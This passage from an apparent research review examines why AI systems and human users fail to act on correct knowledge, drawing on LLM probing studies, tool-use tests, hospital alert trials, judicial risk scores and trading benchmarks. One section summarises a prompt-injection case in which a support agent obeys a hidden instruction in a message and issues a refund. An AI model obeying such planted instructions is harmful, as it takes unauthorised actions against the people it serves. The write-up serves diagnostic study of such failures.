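Researchers train probes on the true answers, so a probe picks up whatever information best predicts those answers, whether or not the model relies on it. A probe might also compute part of the answer itself. To check this, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of formula on the raw facts in the prompt. It estimated an opponent's habits nearly as well as the probe did, but it was close to guessing on harder questions, such as what type of opponent the model faced, so on those questions, at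 least, the model had computed part of the answer.

### Deciding whether to use a tool

A similar problem arises when a model has to decide whether to answer a question itself or use a tool. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) first had four small models answer each question ten times without tools. If a model made even one mistake, they counted it as needing a tool for that question. They then offered the models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search engine for 817 factual questions.

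The models' choices did not match their needs in 27% to 54% of the arithmetic problems and 31% to 42% of the factual questions. Llama-3.2-3B needed the calculator for about half the arithmetic problems and did not use it for three quarters of those. Qwen3-8B mostly made the opposite mistake. In 38% of all the arithmetic problems, it used the calculator even though it had got the answer right ten times out of ten without it.

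These rates depend on a strict definition of need. A model that is right nine times in ten still counts as needing a tool, but answering directly may be reasonable if the tool is slow and a mistake does little harm. Using a calculator needlessly also wastes almost nothing.

Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether a model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would use one. In the two models they traced question by question, most mismatches between need and use occurred when the first probe correctly predicted whether a tool was needed, but the model did the opposite. This happened even when the probe was confident, so the mismatches did not come mainly from borderline cases.

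The researchers also compared the directions in the models' internal activity that the two probes relied on. Just before the models began their answers, these were almost at right angles, so a change along one would barely affect the other. The researchers interpret this as a break between recognising a need and acting on it, but the angle alone is weak evidence, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also usually close to right angles.

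### When the choice settles

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (October 2026), Okcu, Wang and colleagues followed decisions as they formed in the model gpt-oss-20b. The model could see the whole of a small maze drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. In three cases the researchers examined, the model correctly answered that a direction was blocked, although it had chosen to move that way.

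To measure the gap, the researchers used probes to estimate where the model's internal activity placed it in the maze, and inferred from its moves the value it assigned to each position. The gap is the value lost, given those estimates, by making the chosen move instead of the best one. On positions not used to train the probes, the gap was 0.316 when the model had to move at once and 0.199 when it reasoned first.

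The improvement does not seem to come from more accurate beliefs about the model's position. After reasoning, the probes identified its exact location only 13% of the time, down from 35%. The estimates of the model's values were also rough, predicting 29% of the moves made without reasoning and 45% of those made after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Some of the fall in the gap may therefore reflect better estimates of the model's values rather than moves that fitted its beliefs better.

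The researchers also interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a direction. The move it chose changed six times on average and then settled, typically about halfway through. The researchers compared 682 of these changes with the model's answers to six questions about the maze. At least one answer switched between right and wrong in only 2% of the changes. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, all six answers stayed correct, so the model often switched to a worse move without any visible mistake about the maze.

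Okcu and colleagues then tried to control the decision. When they gave the model its own reasoning from a different decision, it usually favoured the move that matched that reasoning. Adding one sentence that recommended the second-choice move often changed its choice. This always worked if, at the point where the sentence was added, the model gave its original final move a probability below 70%. It worked 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 95%.

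Edits to the model's internal activity had much less effect. Pushing the activity in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push of the same strength did. Replacing all the activity at the last 12 words or word fragments with activity from another decision produced the other decision's move in at most 21% of cases.

Despite this result, the model may still use the information the researchers tried to edit, because that information may lie elsewhere in the model or be spread too widely for these edits to change it. The researchers chose that site because it predicted how settled the decision was, which is different from predicting which way the model would move. Internal edits can work well for a simpler choice. Cheng and colleagues corrected between 66% and 100% of mistaken tool decisions by pushing a model's activity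 along the direction associated with using a tool. They could not run an equivalent test on the direction associated with needing a tool, because a model's output does not directly show what it has concluded internally.

### Whether the written reasoning drives the action

STOCKTAKE relies on what agents write, but an agent's written diagnosis may not be the belief that determines its order. A correct diagnosis followed by a bad order may therefore not be a failure to act on knowledge, because the order might follow from another belief that the agent never wrote down.

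Some evidence supports this objection. Sobotka and colleagues found that models' answers often differed from the more accurate information inside them. In the maze, Okcu and colleagues identified 753 decisions where the model clearly stated its final choice. In almost all of them, the model's preference had settled before that statement, typically more than 500 words or word fragments earlier.

But the written reasoning clearly has some influence, since changing it changed the model's moves in the maze. Cheng and colleagues found a similar effect when they had models state whether they needed a tool and then answer the question. Compared with going straight to the question, this changed whether the models used a tool in 18% to 49% of cases. The text probably helps cause the action but doesn't fully explain it.

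The same experiment shows why consistency between words and actions is not enough. Llama-3.1-8B's answers indicated that it needed no tool for any of the factual questions, and it used none. But by the researchers' definition, it needed a search for 28% of them.

A direct test in STOCKTAKE would be to change the diagnosis in an agent's explanation and see whether the order changes. Deb and Krishnan did not do this, so their results show that correct diagnoses and poor orders occur together, but not how the two are connected. Either way, people supervising such an agent can't assume that an order is sensible because the explanation is.

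### Reasoning before acting

Letting a model reason at length can sharply reduce one kind of gap. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, tested 18 models on 1,076 tasks. Each model listed the tools it thought a task required, without using any. Separately, it did the task and was free to use whatever tools it liked. The researchers took the percentage of tasks where the list was right and the tool use was wrong, and subtracted the percentage where the reverse was true. Here are the results for two versions of Qwen3-235B:

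| Tasks | Version | List right, use wrong | List wrong, use right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step needs a tool | Ordinary | 43.87% | 1.29% | 42.58 |
| Every step needs a tool | Reasoning | 4.31% | 2.35% | 1.96 |
| No step needs a tool | Ordinary | 1.76% | 38.94% | −37.18 |
| No step needs a tool | Reasoning | 19.85% | 13.57% | 6.28 |

On tasks where every step needed a tool, the difference fell from 42.58 points to 1.96, and the share of tasks completed correctly rose from 64% to 98%. This is a large practical gain, but it is less clear that the ordinary version could distinguish tasks that needed tools from tasks that didn't. On tasks that needed none, it listed at least one tool 92% of the time. A model that nearly always lists tools will usually be right about tasks that need them, even if it can't distinguish the two kinds.

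Reasoning did not help every model. DeepSeek-R1, an older reasoning model, had a difference of 44.51 points on tasks that needed tools. Reasoning also did little to stop models from using tools they had correctly judged unnecessary. On tasks that needed no tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this 23% of the time without extended reasoning and 42% of the time with it. On mixed tasks, where only some steps needed a tool, GPT-5 listed the right tools but used the wrong set 74% of the time.

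A small difference can also hide many errors, because the two kinds of mismatch cancel out. GPT-4o's difference on the mixed tasks was exactly zero, but both its list and its tool use were wrong in 89% of them. To tell whether a change has helped, developers should look at the separate percentages as well as the difference.

### Training and planning

Developers can train a model on the decision itself as well as on the reasoning before it. In the bandit task, Schmied and colleagues trained a model on examples of the standard method's choices, and it then did about as well as that method, whether or not the examples included the reasoning behind each choice. However, this approach requires a good expert to copy, and when the expert is a short program, a developer could run the program instead.

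Reinforcement learning needs only a score for the result, so it is useful where no such expert exists. Schmied and colleagues also used it to train their smallest model to play noughts and crosses. Against an opponent that moved at random, the model's average result rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win, 0 a draw and −1 a loss. However, the score can reward the wrong behaviour. An ordering agent that lost points only for running out of stock would learn to overspend on air freight.

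Another approach is to make the agent write a plan and then follow it. *PaperGuide* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with small models that answer questions about scientific papers. Such models often repeat a failed search, even after noting that the answer is probably in another section. The researchers rewarded the models separately for the quality of the plan and for the final answer. The paper's main measure, which combines accuracy with the number of steps taken, rose by an average of 5.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 3.2% for one with 7 billion.

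These gains are modest, and they show that the agents worked more efficiently, not that they followed their own conclusions more often. Following a plan can also lead to bad outcomes when conditions change. An importer's agent that plans to stop ordering until a port clears may run out of stock by sticking to that plan. The agent needs to recognise when to revise its plan, and it could fail to act on that judgement too.

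### Leaving the action to separate software

Developers can also have the model make the judgement and a separate program choose the action, whereas limits in code only block certain actions. Suppose an ordering agent estimates a 90% chance that the importer will be 15 units short next week. Flying in a unit costs $15 and prevents a $20 loss if a customer wants it. If leftover units have no value, flying in all 15 saves an average of $45. If the chance of a shortage is only 60%, flying them in loses an average of $45. A few lines of code can make this comparison correctly every time.

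Cheng and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea on new questions. They forced the model to use a tool when the probe indicated a need for one and prevented it from using one otherwise.

| Model and questions | Mismatches before | Mismatches after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, factual | 30.5% | 19.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 28.7% | 15.9% |

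The first result is less impressive than it looks because Qwen3-8B needed the calculator for only about 14% of the arithmetic problems, so never allowing the calculator would have cut its mismatches to about 14%. The third result is better evidence because Llama-3.1-8B needed the calculator for about 41% of the problems, and the probe had to distinguish those from the rest. The researchers counted mismatches and did not report whether the models answered more questions correctly. The method also requires access to a model's internal activity, which the makers of many commercial models don't provide.

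Software that uses a model's stated confidence avoids that requirement but inherits any errors in the confidence, as in the abstention tests described earlier.

A separate program also needs a list of possible actions and a value for each outcome. This is realistic for games, bets and stock orders. It is much harder for an agent that edits software or negotiates a contract, because nobody can list every useful next step in advance. In those cases, the model has to choose the action itself, and a program can at most check parts of it, such as whether the agent ran the tests it said it would.

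STOCKTAKE would be a good place to test a separate program for choosing actions, since it has known costs and a short list of actions. Developers could ask each model for the probability of every hidden condition and pass those probabilities to the part of the reference policy that chooses the order. If costs fell close to the reference policy's, the models' judgements would be good enough and their choice of orders would be the problem. If costs stayed high, the models would understand the situation less well than they seemed to when they named the right disruption.

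## Getting people to act well on a correct recommendation

How people respond to a system's output depends partly on how much work it creates. Suppose a hospital screens 1,000 patients for a condition that 20 of them (2%) have. The test has a *sensitivity* of 85%, meaning it flags 85% of ill patients, and a *specificity* of 90%, meaning it clears 90% of healthy ones. It flags 17 ill patients and 98 healthy ones, so only 15% of the 115 alerts are right. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, staff spend about 19 hours checking them all.

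That is 68 minutes of checking for each ill patient found, which may be worthwhile. But most of the alerts staff check are false alarms. Someone who checks ten alerts has about a one in five chance of finding no ill patients, and will reasonably expect the next alert to be false too. Busy staff then start closing alerts unread, without knowing which ones matter. If they read only half the alerts, the share of ill patients they find falls from 85% to about 43%.

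Cutting false alarms therefore helps more here than detecting more cases. Raising the sensitivity to 95% would flag two more ill patients and leave staff with 117 alerts. Raising the specificity to 95% instead would cut the alerts to 66, of which 26% would be correct, and the work to 11 hours.

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023. Ignoring the rest may have been reasonable, because in the outside test described earlier, only 12% of the model's alerts were correct, and many others came after doctors had begun treatment.

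### A correct alert that did not help patients

In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island to an alert or to usual care. The alert reported that a blood test already met the standard definition of kidney injury, so it was almost always right. Only 11 of the patients turned out not to have the condition, because of laboratory errors, so false alarms can't explain the trial's result. The alert was also fast, as patients typically entered the trial half an hour after meeting the definition.

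The alert appeared whenever someone who could order treatment opened the patient's record, but nurses and pharmacists did not receive it. It kept returning until the recipient agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis, and either response silenced it for 48 hours. It linked to a list of low-risk tests but gave no advice about the particular patient, such as which drug to stop.

Within 14 days, 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the usual-care group had died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe kidney injury. Clinicians noticed the alerts, since they recorded the injury in 70% of cases with an alert and 63% without one. They also ordered intravenous fluids slightly more often, for 38% of patients compared with 35%, but consulted kidney specialists equally often in both groups.

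In the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died within 14 days, compared with 8.6% in the usual-care group. Wilson and colleagues found that extra fluids, the number of other alerts and the type of clinician did not explain the difference. They suggest that the alert may have distracted staff from more important work, or led them to act when nothing was needed.

They think chance is an unlikely explanation, partly because the death rate in these two hospitals before the trial was also 8.6%. But they grouped the hospitals by teaching status only after seeing that results varied between them, which makes the finding less reliable than its statistics suggest. Across all six hospitals, 8.9% of patients in each group died. This evidence does not establish that the alert killed people, but the possible harm is a reason to test alerts before using them widely.

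A more specific alert may work better. Wilson later led a randomised trial with more than 5,000 patients who had a kidney injury and were taking drugs that could worsen it. The alerts led clinicians to stop more of these drugs, and outcomes improved in one subgroup, according to MDedge's *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (2022). A benefit in one subgroup is weak evidence, but the alerts did change prescribing as intended.

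*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies of kidney alerts, with 41,837 patients, and found no reduction in deaths. The alerts were associated with fewer injuries getting worse and with less use of anti-inflammatory drugs that can harm the kidneys.

### Warnings that staff used

TREWS, the sepsis system described earlier, got a much better response from clinicians than Epic's model did. Its developers worked with nurses and intensive care doctors, and after feedback from clinicians they made the system wait for a sign of organ damage before sending an alert. Waiting leaves less time to act, but it gives the clinician a visible reason to take the alert seriously.

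*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS produced 31,591 alerts in 469,419 patient encounters, or about 67 per thousand. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. The higher share of correct alerts may explain much of the clinicians' response. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* gives much of the credit to clinicians' role in the design, but acknowledges that the two systems also differed in training data, definition of sepsis and hospital support.

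The evidence that TREWS saves lives comes from Adams and colleagues' (2022) comparison of response times, described earlier, which was not randomised. In a randomised trial of a different sepsis alert at a single centre in Thailand, patients in the alert group were treated faster. About 68% of them got antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with 60% under standard care, according to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*.

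A randomised trial found fewer deaths with CONCERN, a system that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate in the next 24 hours. A worried nurse checks a patient more often and writes more notes, sometimes before blood tests or vital signs show a problem. The software converts these patterns in nurses' records into a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list and updates it every hour. Every nurse and prescriber on the patient's team can see the icon, and it doesn't interrupt their work.

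In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomly chose which of 74 hospital units would display the icon and analysed 60,893 hospital stays. The death rate was 0.55% with the icon and 0.95% without it, or one death avoided for every 250 patients, according to NEJM Journal Watch. After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of death at any given time was 36% lower with the icon. The average stay was 158 hours with the icon and 173 hours without it.

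These figures include a death only if it was the patient's first serious event. A patient who was unexpectedly transferred to intensive care and later died there counted as a transfer. Unexpected transfers were more common with the icon (1.53% of stays compared with 1.35%), so the figures may have missed more deaths in that group. But the increase in transfers was less than half as large as the fall in deaths, so it probably doesn't explain the whole benefit.

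| System | How staff saw the warning | Who saw it | Random assignment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney alert | Pop-up on opening the record | People who could order treatment | Yes, by patient | No overall benefit |
| TREWS | Alert with a page for recording an evaluation | Clinicians treating the patient | No | Lower mortality where clinicians responded quickly |
| CONCERN | Coloured icon on the patient list | All nurses and prescribers on the team | Yes, by hospital unit | Fewer deaths, more transfers to intensive care |

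The comparison doesn't prove that icons work better than pop-ups, because the systems also warned about different conditions in different patients. To find out, a hospital would have to randomly assign units to see the same score as either an icon or a pop-up.

CONCERN is also a partial exception to the pattern in the healthcare AI review described earlier, where the systems with a clear benefit led to one specific action. A red icon doesn't specify an action, but hospital staff already know to check a deteriorating patient more often, call a doctor or arrange a transfer. Kidney injury has no definitive treatment, so clinicians could do less in response to a correct warning about it.

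### When the user has to supply the facts

Clinicians usually know which symptoms matter, but a member of the public asking a chatbot may not. Bean and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised study of 1,298 people, described in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026). Language models working alone identified the correct condition in 94.9% of medical scenarios, while people using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases. A perfect model working alone would have scored only about five points higher, so most of the failures came from the exchange between the model and its user.

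In that exchange, the user may leave out a symptom that would change the answer, or the model may mention the right condition and the user may choose a different one. We can't tell from the two percentages how often each of these problems happened.

Hua and colleagues studied how models get information from a patient, using more recent models but no real patients. They wrote four cases that start with a vague message and become more serious. In one, the patient reports vomiting and suspects food poisoning. Later messages reveal diabetes, a missed insulin injection and abnormal breathing, which suggest ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication. The researchers ran each case once on each of three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

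In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model's first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. None of the three models asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medication in that reply. A patient who felt reassured and closed the chat after that reply would never have mentioned the diabetes. The models did better when the first message was "chest hurt". All three then listed emergency symptoms and asked questions.

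The researchers then told the models to ask the most urgent questions first, correct unsafe plans and write a summary that the patient could read to a clinician. With this instruction, no model gave home-care advice in its first reply, and 10 of the 12 conversations included a summary, compared with none before. But only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication at the start. The instruction changed the order of the conversation more reliably than it improved the questions. The test had no real users, so it can't show whether patients would act on the better-ordered advice.

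What users tell the model can also distort its judgement. Hua and colleagues cite an evaluation in which ChatGPT Health advised people to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the cases that needed emergency care. In borderline cases, the odds of its advice changing were about 12 times as high when it was told that friends or family had played down the symptoms, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care.

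### Combining a prediction with an expert's own opinion

An expert who receives a prediction usually has an opinion already and has to decide how far to change it. In an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), professional radiologists saw an AI system's probabilities as well as their own information about each patient. The AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, according to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026). The data show *automation neglect*, the tendency to give a prediction less weight than it deserves.

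Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, and the AI finds new evidence that is 6 times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. The chance should rise to 60%. A radiologist who gives this evidence half its proper weight multiplies the odds by about 2.4 (the square root of 6) instead of 6 and reaches only 38%. If the threshold for treatment is 50%, the patient goes untreated.

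But giving the AI's evidence full weight can be too much, because the radiologist and the AI are looking at the same image. If the AI's evidence only repeated what the radiologist had already taken into account, the estimate should stay at 20%.

Experts may also change how they treat a system as they get used to it. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists initially rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged, but only 12% by the second year.

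The radiologists' increased agreement with the AI could mean that they learned when to trust it, or that they checked it less carefully as the number of scans each read per month nearly doubled. Patient mortality did not change, so there is no sign of serious harm, but there is also no evidence that the extra agreement improved diagnoses. Some radiologists rejected half of the clots the AI flagged while others accepted nearly all of them, which suggests that a patient's diagnosis could depend on who read the scan.

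### Judges with other aims

People can also depart from a recommendation because they are trying to achieve something else. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied judges who received scores for offenders' risk of reoffending. The judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but the researchers detected no improvement in public safety or fall in imprisonment. In an earlier version of the study, they also found that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

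The judges systematically departed from the recommendations, which suggests that they had aims besides preventing crime. For example, a judge might give a 19-year-old a lighter sentence because young people are less to blame for their actions, even if they are more likely to reoffend. A more accurate risk score would not change that judge's mind. Requiring judges to follow the score would mean deciding that the risk of reoffending matters more than blame, which is a decision about the purpose of sentencing.

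Discretion can also introduce unfairness. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a tool in Kentucky that was meant to get more defendants released before trial. Judges rejected its recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Racial disparities grew, and the total number of releases did not rise. The Institute notes that in other places, human discretion has corrected bias in the algorithm.

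Judges may also use a risk score to justify a decision rather than to make it. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) found from interviews that judges in four large American criminal courts cited the scores selectively in pretrial hearings, to support harsher measures. A court that measured only how often judges agreed with the scores would count these cases as successful use.

### When to remove the human step

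When people often reject good recommendations, letting the system act alone is an improvement only if their mistakes do more harm than the system's mistakes that they would have caught. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 950 are right. Staff reject 30 of the 50 wrong ones, but also 70 of the right ones. Their final decisions include 90 mistakes, compared with 50 if they had accepted everything.

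The answer can change if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If following a wrong recommendation does 5 units of harm and rejecting a right one does 1, the staff's decisions do 170 units of harm, while accepting everything would do 250. With these numbers, the human step is worth keeping if following a wrong recommendation is more than about 2.3 times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

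A trial in Kenya provides real figures of this kind. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without advice from a language model. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The model checked the officers' notes and raised a red alert for anything it classified as wrong or harmful. Experts then reviewed 1,000 of these alerts.

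| Experts' review of 1,000 red alerts | Cases |
|---|---|
| Advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 |
| Advice neutral | 40 |
| Advice somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 |
| Officer followed the advice fully | 195 |
| Officer followed it partly | 573 |
| Officer did not follow it | 232 |
| Officer's decision on whether to follow it was unjustified | 716 |

Taken at face value, this is a strong argument for following the model automatically. Even if the officers had caught all 42 pieces of bad advice, that would make up for the 716 unjustified decisions only if each piece of bad advice were about 17 times as harmful as an unjustified decision.

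But a clinic could not simply remove the officers, because the model depended on the notes they wrote after examining patients. The experts also judged the cases afterwards, without seeing the patients, and an officer might have had a good reason for a decision without recording it in the notes. Many of the decisions that the experts called unjustified may have been minor, since in most cases the officer followed at least part of the advice.

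The trial's main result doesn't show how much harm those decisions did. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the advice and 2.0% of the others. The two groups were unevenly spread across clinics, and after adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the advice (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). Failures were so rare that even perfect advice, always followed, could have prevented only about 20 failures per 1,000 patients.

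Some actions leave no time for a person to review them. A car that detects a collision 1.2 seconds away has to brake by itself, whereas a judge setting a sentence has time to consider facts that the score leaves out. Between these extremes, a hospital can automate part of the response. Only 17% of the patients in Wilson and colleagues' alert group had a urine test within a day, although the alert linked to a list that included the test. Software could order it automatically and let a clinician cancel it. Automatically starting intravenous fluids would be much riskier, because too much fluid can harm a patient and cancelling the order does not remove fluid already given.

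When a person makes the final decision, it helps to record why they rejected a recommendation. If a nurse rejects a warning because the blood sample was contaminated, the nurse has information that the model lacks, and the developers may be able to add it. If staff give no reason and their rejections usually turn out to be wrong, the hospital has better grounds for automating that action. It could still leave other actions to staff.

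## Finding out which step of a pipeline loses the value

When a system's alerts don't improve results, its owners have to decide whether to pay for a better model or change what happens after the alert. They can compare the two by replacing one part of the pipeline with a much better version, leaving the rest alone, and measuring how much results improve.

### Replacing one part at a time

Suppose a company values its pipeline on a scale where 0 means having no system and 100 is the best achievable result. It collects past cases for which it knows how every possible action would have turned out, and runs them four times:

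| | Present policy | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| Present judgements | 20 | 65 |
| Perfect judgements | 30 | 100 |

Replacing only the policy gains 45, and replacing only the judgements gains 10. Replacing both gains 80, which is 25 more than the two separate gains combined. Better judgements add 35 under the reference policy but only 10 under the present one, so the present policy loses most of their value.

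Perfect judgements would add 10 under the current policy, but 35 once the company has fixed its policy. A team that tested only a better model might therefore wrongly conclude that prediction hardly matters. The company should start with the policy and then return to the model. If it needs a single figure for each part, it can average the gain from fixing that part first and the gain from fixing it last. This average, the *Shapley value*, is 57.5 for the policy and 22.5 for the judgements.

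No real model is perfect, so the company should also run the test with the best model it could get. It can then find which part of the action side loses value by changing the threshold, the delay and the size of each action one at a time.

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes an early test of this kind on software that captions photographs. One part of the software listed the objects and activities in a picture, another wrote possible captions from the list, and a third picked the best caption. The researchers paid people to correct the output of one part at a time, fed the corrections back into the system and asked others to rate the resulting captions.

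| Part corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Object and activity detector | 68.0% |
| Caption writer | 59.3% |
| Caption picker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The designers had expected that improving the detector would help most. The complete set of corrections for 1,000 pictures cost $1,850, which is probably much less than it would have cost to improve the wrong part.

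Correcting the output of one step can also make the final result worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer. After people corrected the list, the captioning step rated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely and described a person instead.

### What makes a reference policy fair

A reference policy with more information than the system under test can make the wrong step look faulty. Suppose the company used one that had data on what was about to happen. It would score 100 whether the judgements were good or bad, because it wouldn't need them. The test would then show a gain of 80 from fixing the policy and no further gain from fixing prediction. The company might spend its whole budget on the policy and still reach only 65, because the other 35 depends on having more information.

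STOCKTAKE avoids this problem. But Deb and Krishnan note that a similar benchmark, RetailBench, compares agents with a rule that uses data the agents never see, and that AIM-Bench compares them with the orders that would have been best in hindsight.

Besides the same information, a fair reference needs the same permitted actions, costs and deadlines, and should face the same events. It doesn't have to be the best possible policy, but if a better one exists, the test underestimates how much value is lost between prediction and action. The choice of action must also make a difference to the outcome. Deb and Krishnan discarded simulated worlds where their reference did hardly better than a rule that ignored every warning, because good and bad decisions led to similar losses there.

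### Finding the faulty step in an agent's run

Developers can use replacement to find where a single run went wrong. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund, decides to obey, and issues the refund. The agent's mistake was deciding to obey, one step before the refund that did the harm.

Shah's method keeps everything before a given step unchanged, lets the agent choose again from there many times, and counts how often the run still ends badly. Starting again from an early, harmless step also rescues some runs, because the agent gets another chance to avoid the later mistake. The method therefore attributes the failure to the last step at which choosing again still makes a clear difference. If two steps cause a failure only together, it divides the responsibility between them using Shapley values,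 which were 0.44 and 0.45 in one artificial case. Shah tested the method only on artificial cases with known causes. The usual alternative is to have a language model read the record of a failed run, but even the best model identifies the faulty step only about 14% of the time.

A single successful re-run is poor evidence that a step caused the failure. *CausalFlow* (2026) holds a step responsible if at least one replacement turns failure into success. If an agent has a 20% chance of succeeding on any re-run, five useless replacements will produce at least one success 67% of the time. *Repairs for Whom?* (Liao and Liang, 2026) avoids this by subtracting the success rate of re-runs in which the agent repeats its original action.

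They also found that the re-runs should use the agent that will carry out the repair. In simulated household tasks, when they chose repairs for a 7-billion-parameter model using re-runs of a 14-billion-parameter model, the smaller model's success rate was 25 percentage points lower than when they used its own re-runs. The larger model often needed help at different points, or none at all. The gap was 55 to 60 points when they chose repairs for an agent using re-runs of a newer version of it, which had been through one round of training on successful repairs. Developers should therefore repeat the test whenever they update an agent.

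### When luck looks like skill

A good result can hide a faulty step. Suppose the stock market rises 30% in a year, and stocks that were already rising gain 45% as a group. An agent that buys some of these stocks makes 42%. It beat the market by 12 points, but its choice of individual stocks lowered its return by 3 points compared with buying the whole group.

*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates these effects using KTD-Fin, a stock-trading benchmark. Ten language models each managed 1 million yuan in a simulation of the Chinese market from January 2024 to April 2026. They could buy the stocks in the CSI 300 index, and their only data were prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them.

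A model might have memorized how real stocks moved, so the benchmark replaced stock names with labels and dates with day numbers. The researchers then asked ten models to identify the original stocks and dates. Even with five guesses at the stock, no model got both the stock and the approximate date right more than 1.5% of the time.

In a separate test with the real names visible, one model justified its purchases with facts not in the data, such as a company's leading position in the liquor business. Hiding the names removed these reasons but barely changed its typical return, which was −2.1% with the names and −1.8% without.

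For each day, Zhu and colleagues estimated how much stocks moved in general and how much of the rest went with nine traits, such as recent gains and volatility. They credited whatever remained to the choice of individual stocks. These are the five models that beat the index, which rose 36.9%, and the one that did worst:

| Model | Median return | From the market | From traits | From stock selection |
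|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.3% | +41.8 | +29.2 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | +61.3% | +40.0 | +11.8 | −14.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | +61.0% | +42.5 | +15.5 | −4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8% | +35.0 | +16.6 | +0.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +56.3% | +29.6 | +26.4 | −7.4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2% | +32.1 | +22.0 | −77.8 |

The last three columns are averages over several runs, so they don't add up to the median return. Of the ten models, only Claude Opus 4.7 avoided losing money through stock selection, and its gain was close to zero. GPT-5.5 had the second-highest return but ranked sixth on stock selection.

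The gains from traits may not have been luck, because a model may have had good reasons to favour stocks that were already rising. But all ten models gained at least 11 points this way, and one period can't show whether the preference would pay off in another. The breakdown also suggests that needless trading may be part of the problem, because the four models with the worst selection results traded much more than the others.

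If deaths fall after a hospital installs new software in spring, the end of the flu season may be the cause. The hospital needs a comparison group to rule that out.

### Testing a real system in stages

Replaying past cases works well in markets, as it did with Raven-Agent's forecasts. But a hospital doesn't know how its past patients would have fared with other treatments, so it usually has to test the system on new patients.

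A team can begin with *silent running*, in which the system processes live cases but staff don't see its output. The team can then check the predictions and count the alerts staff would have received. Because nobody acts on the predictions, this avoids the misleading accuracy figures that can appear after deployment.

*The silent trial* describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50, no better than chance, in silent running. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was blocked, and the image format had changed. After the developers corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent tests.

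*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* also calls for checks on different patient groups and on difficult inputs, such as scans distorted by metal implants. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that staff on a lung cancer project used silent running to choose settings and prepare safety documents. But practice varies widely, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found no formal guidance for silent trials in healthcare.

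Silent running can't show how staff would respond, but a simulation can help. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* compares models that predict which surgical patients will return to hospital. Some models give a result straight after surgery and others only on the day of discharge, and staff can see a limited number of patients each day. With these constraints, an early prediction could be more useful than a more accurate late one.

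The next stage is to start using the system on only one ward, with someone following each alert to see whether it arrived, who opened it, how long they took and whether treatment was available. If staff open only 5 of the first 40 alerts, the hospital should fix that before paying for a large trial. This stage can't establish that the system is safe, because even if it harms none of the first 300 patients, the true rate of harm could still be about 1%.

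### What to randomise, and for how many people

A randomised trial should usually have the system make a prediction for everyone and randomise whether staff see it. Comparing the two groups then tests the whole pipeline, and researchers can still check the predictions in both.

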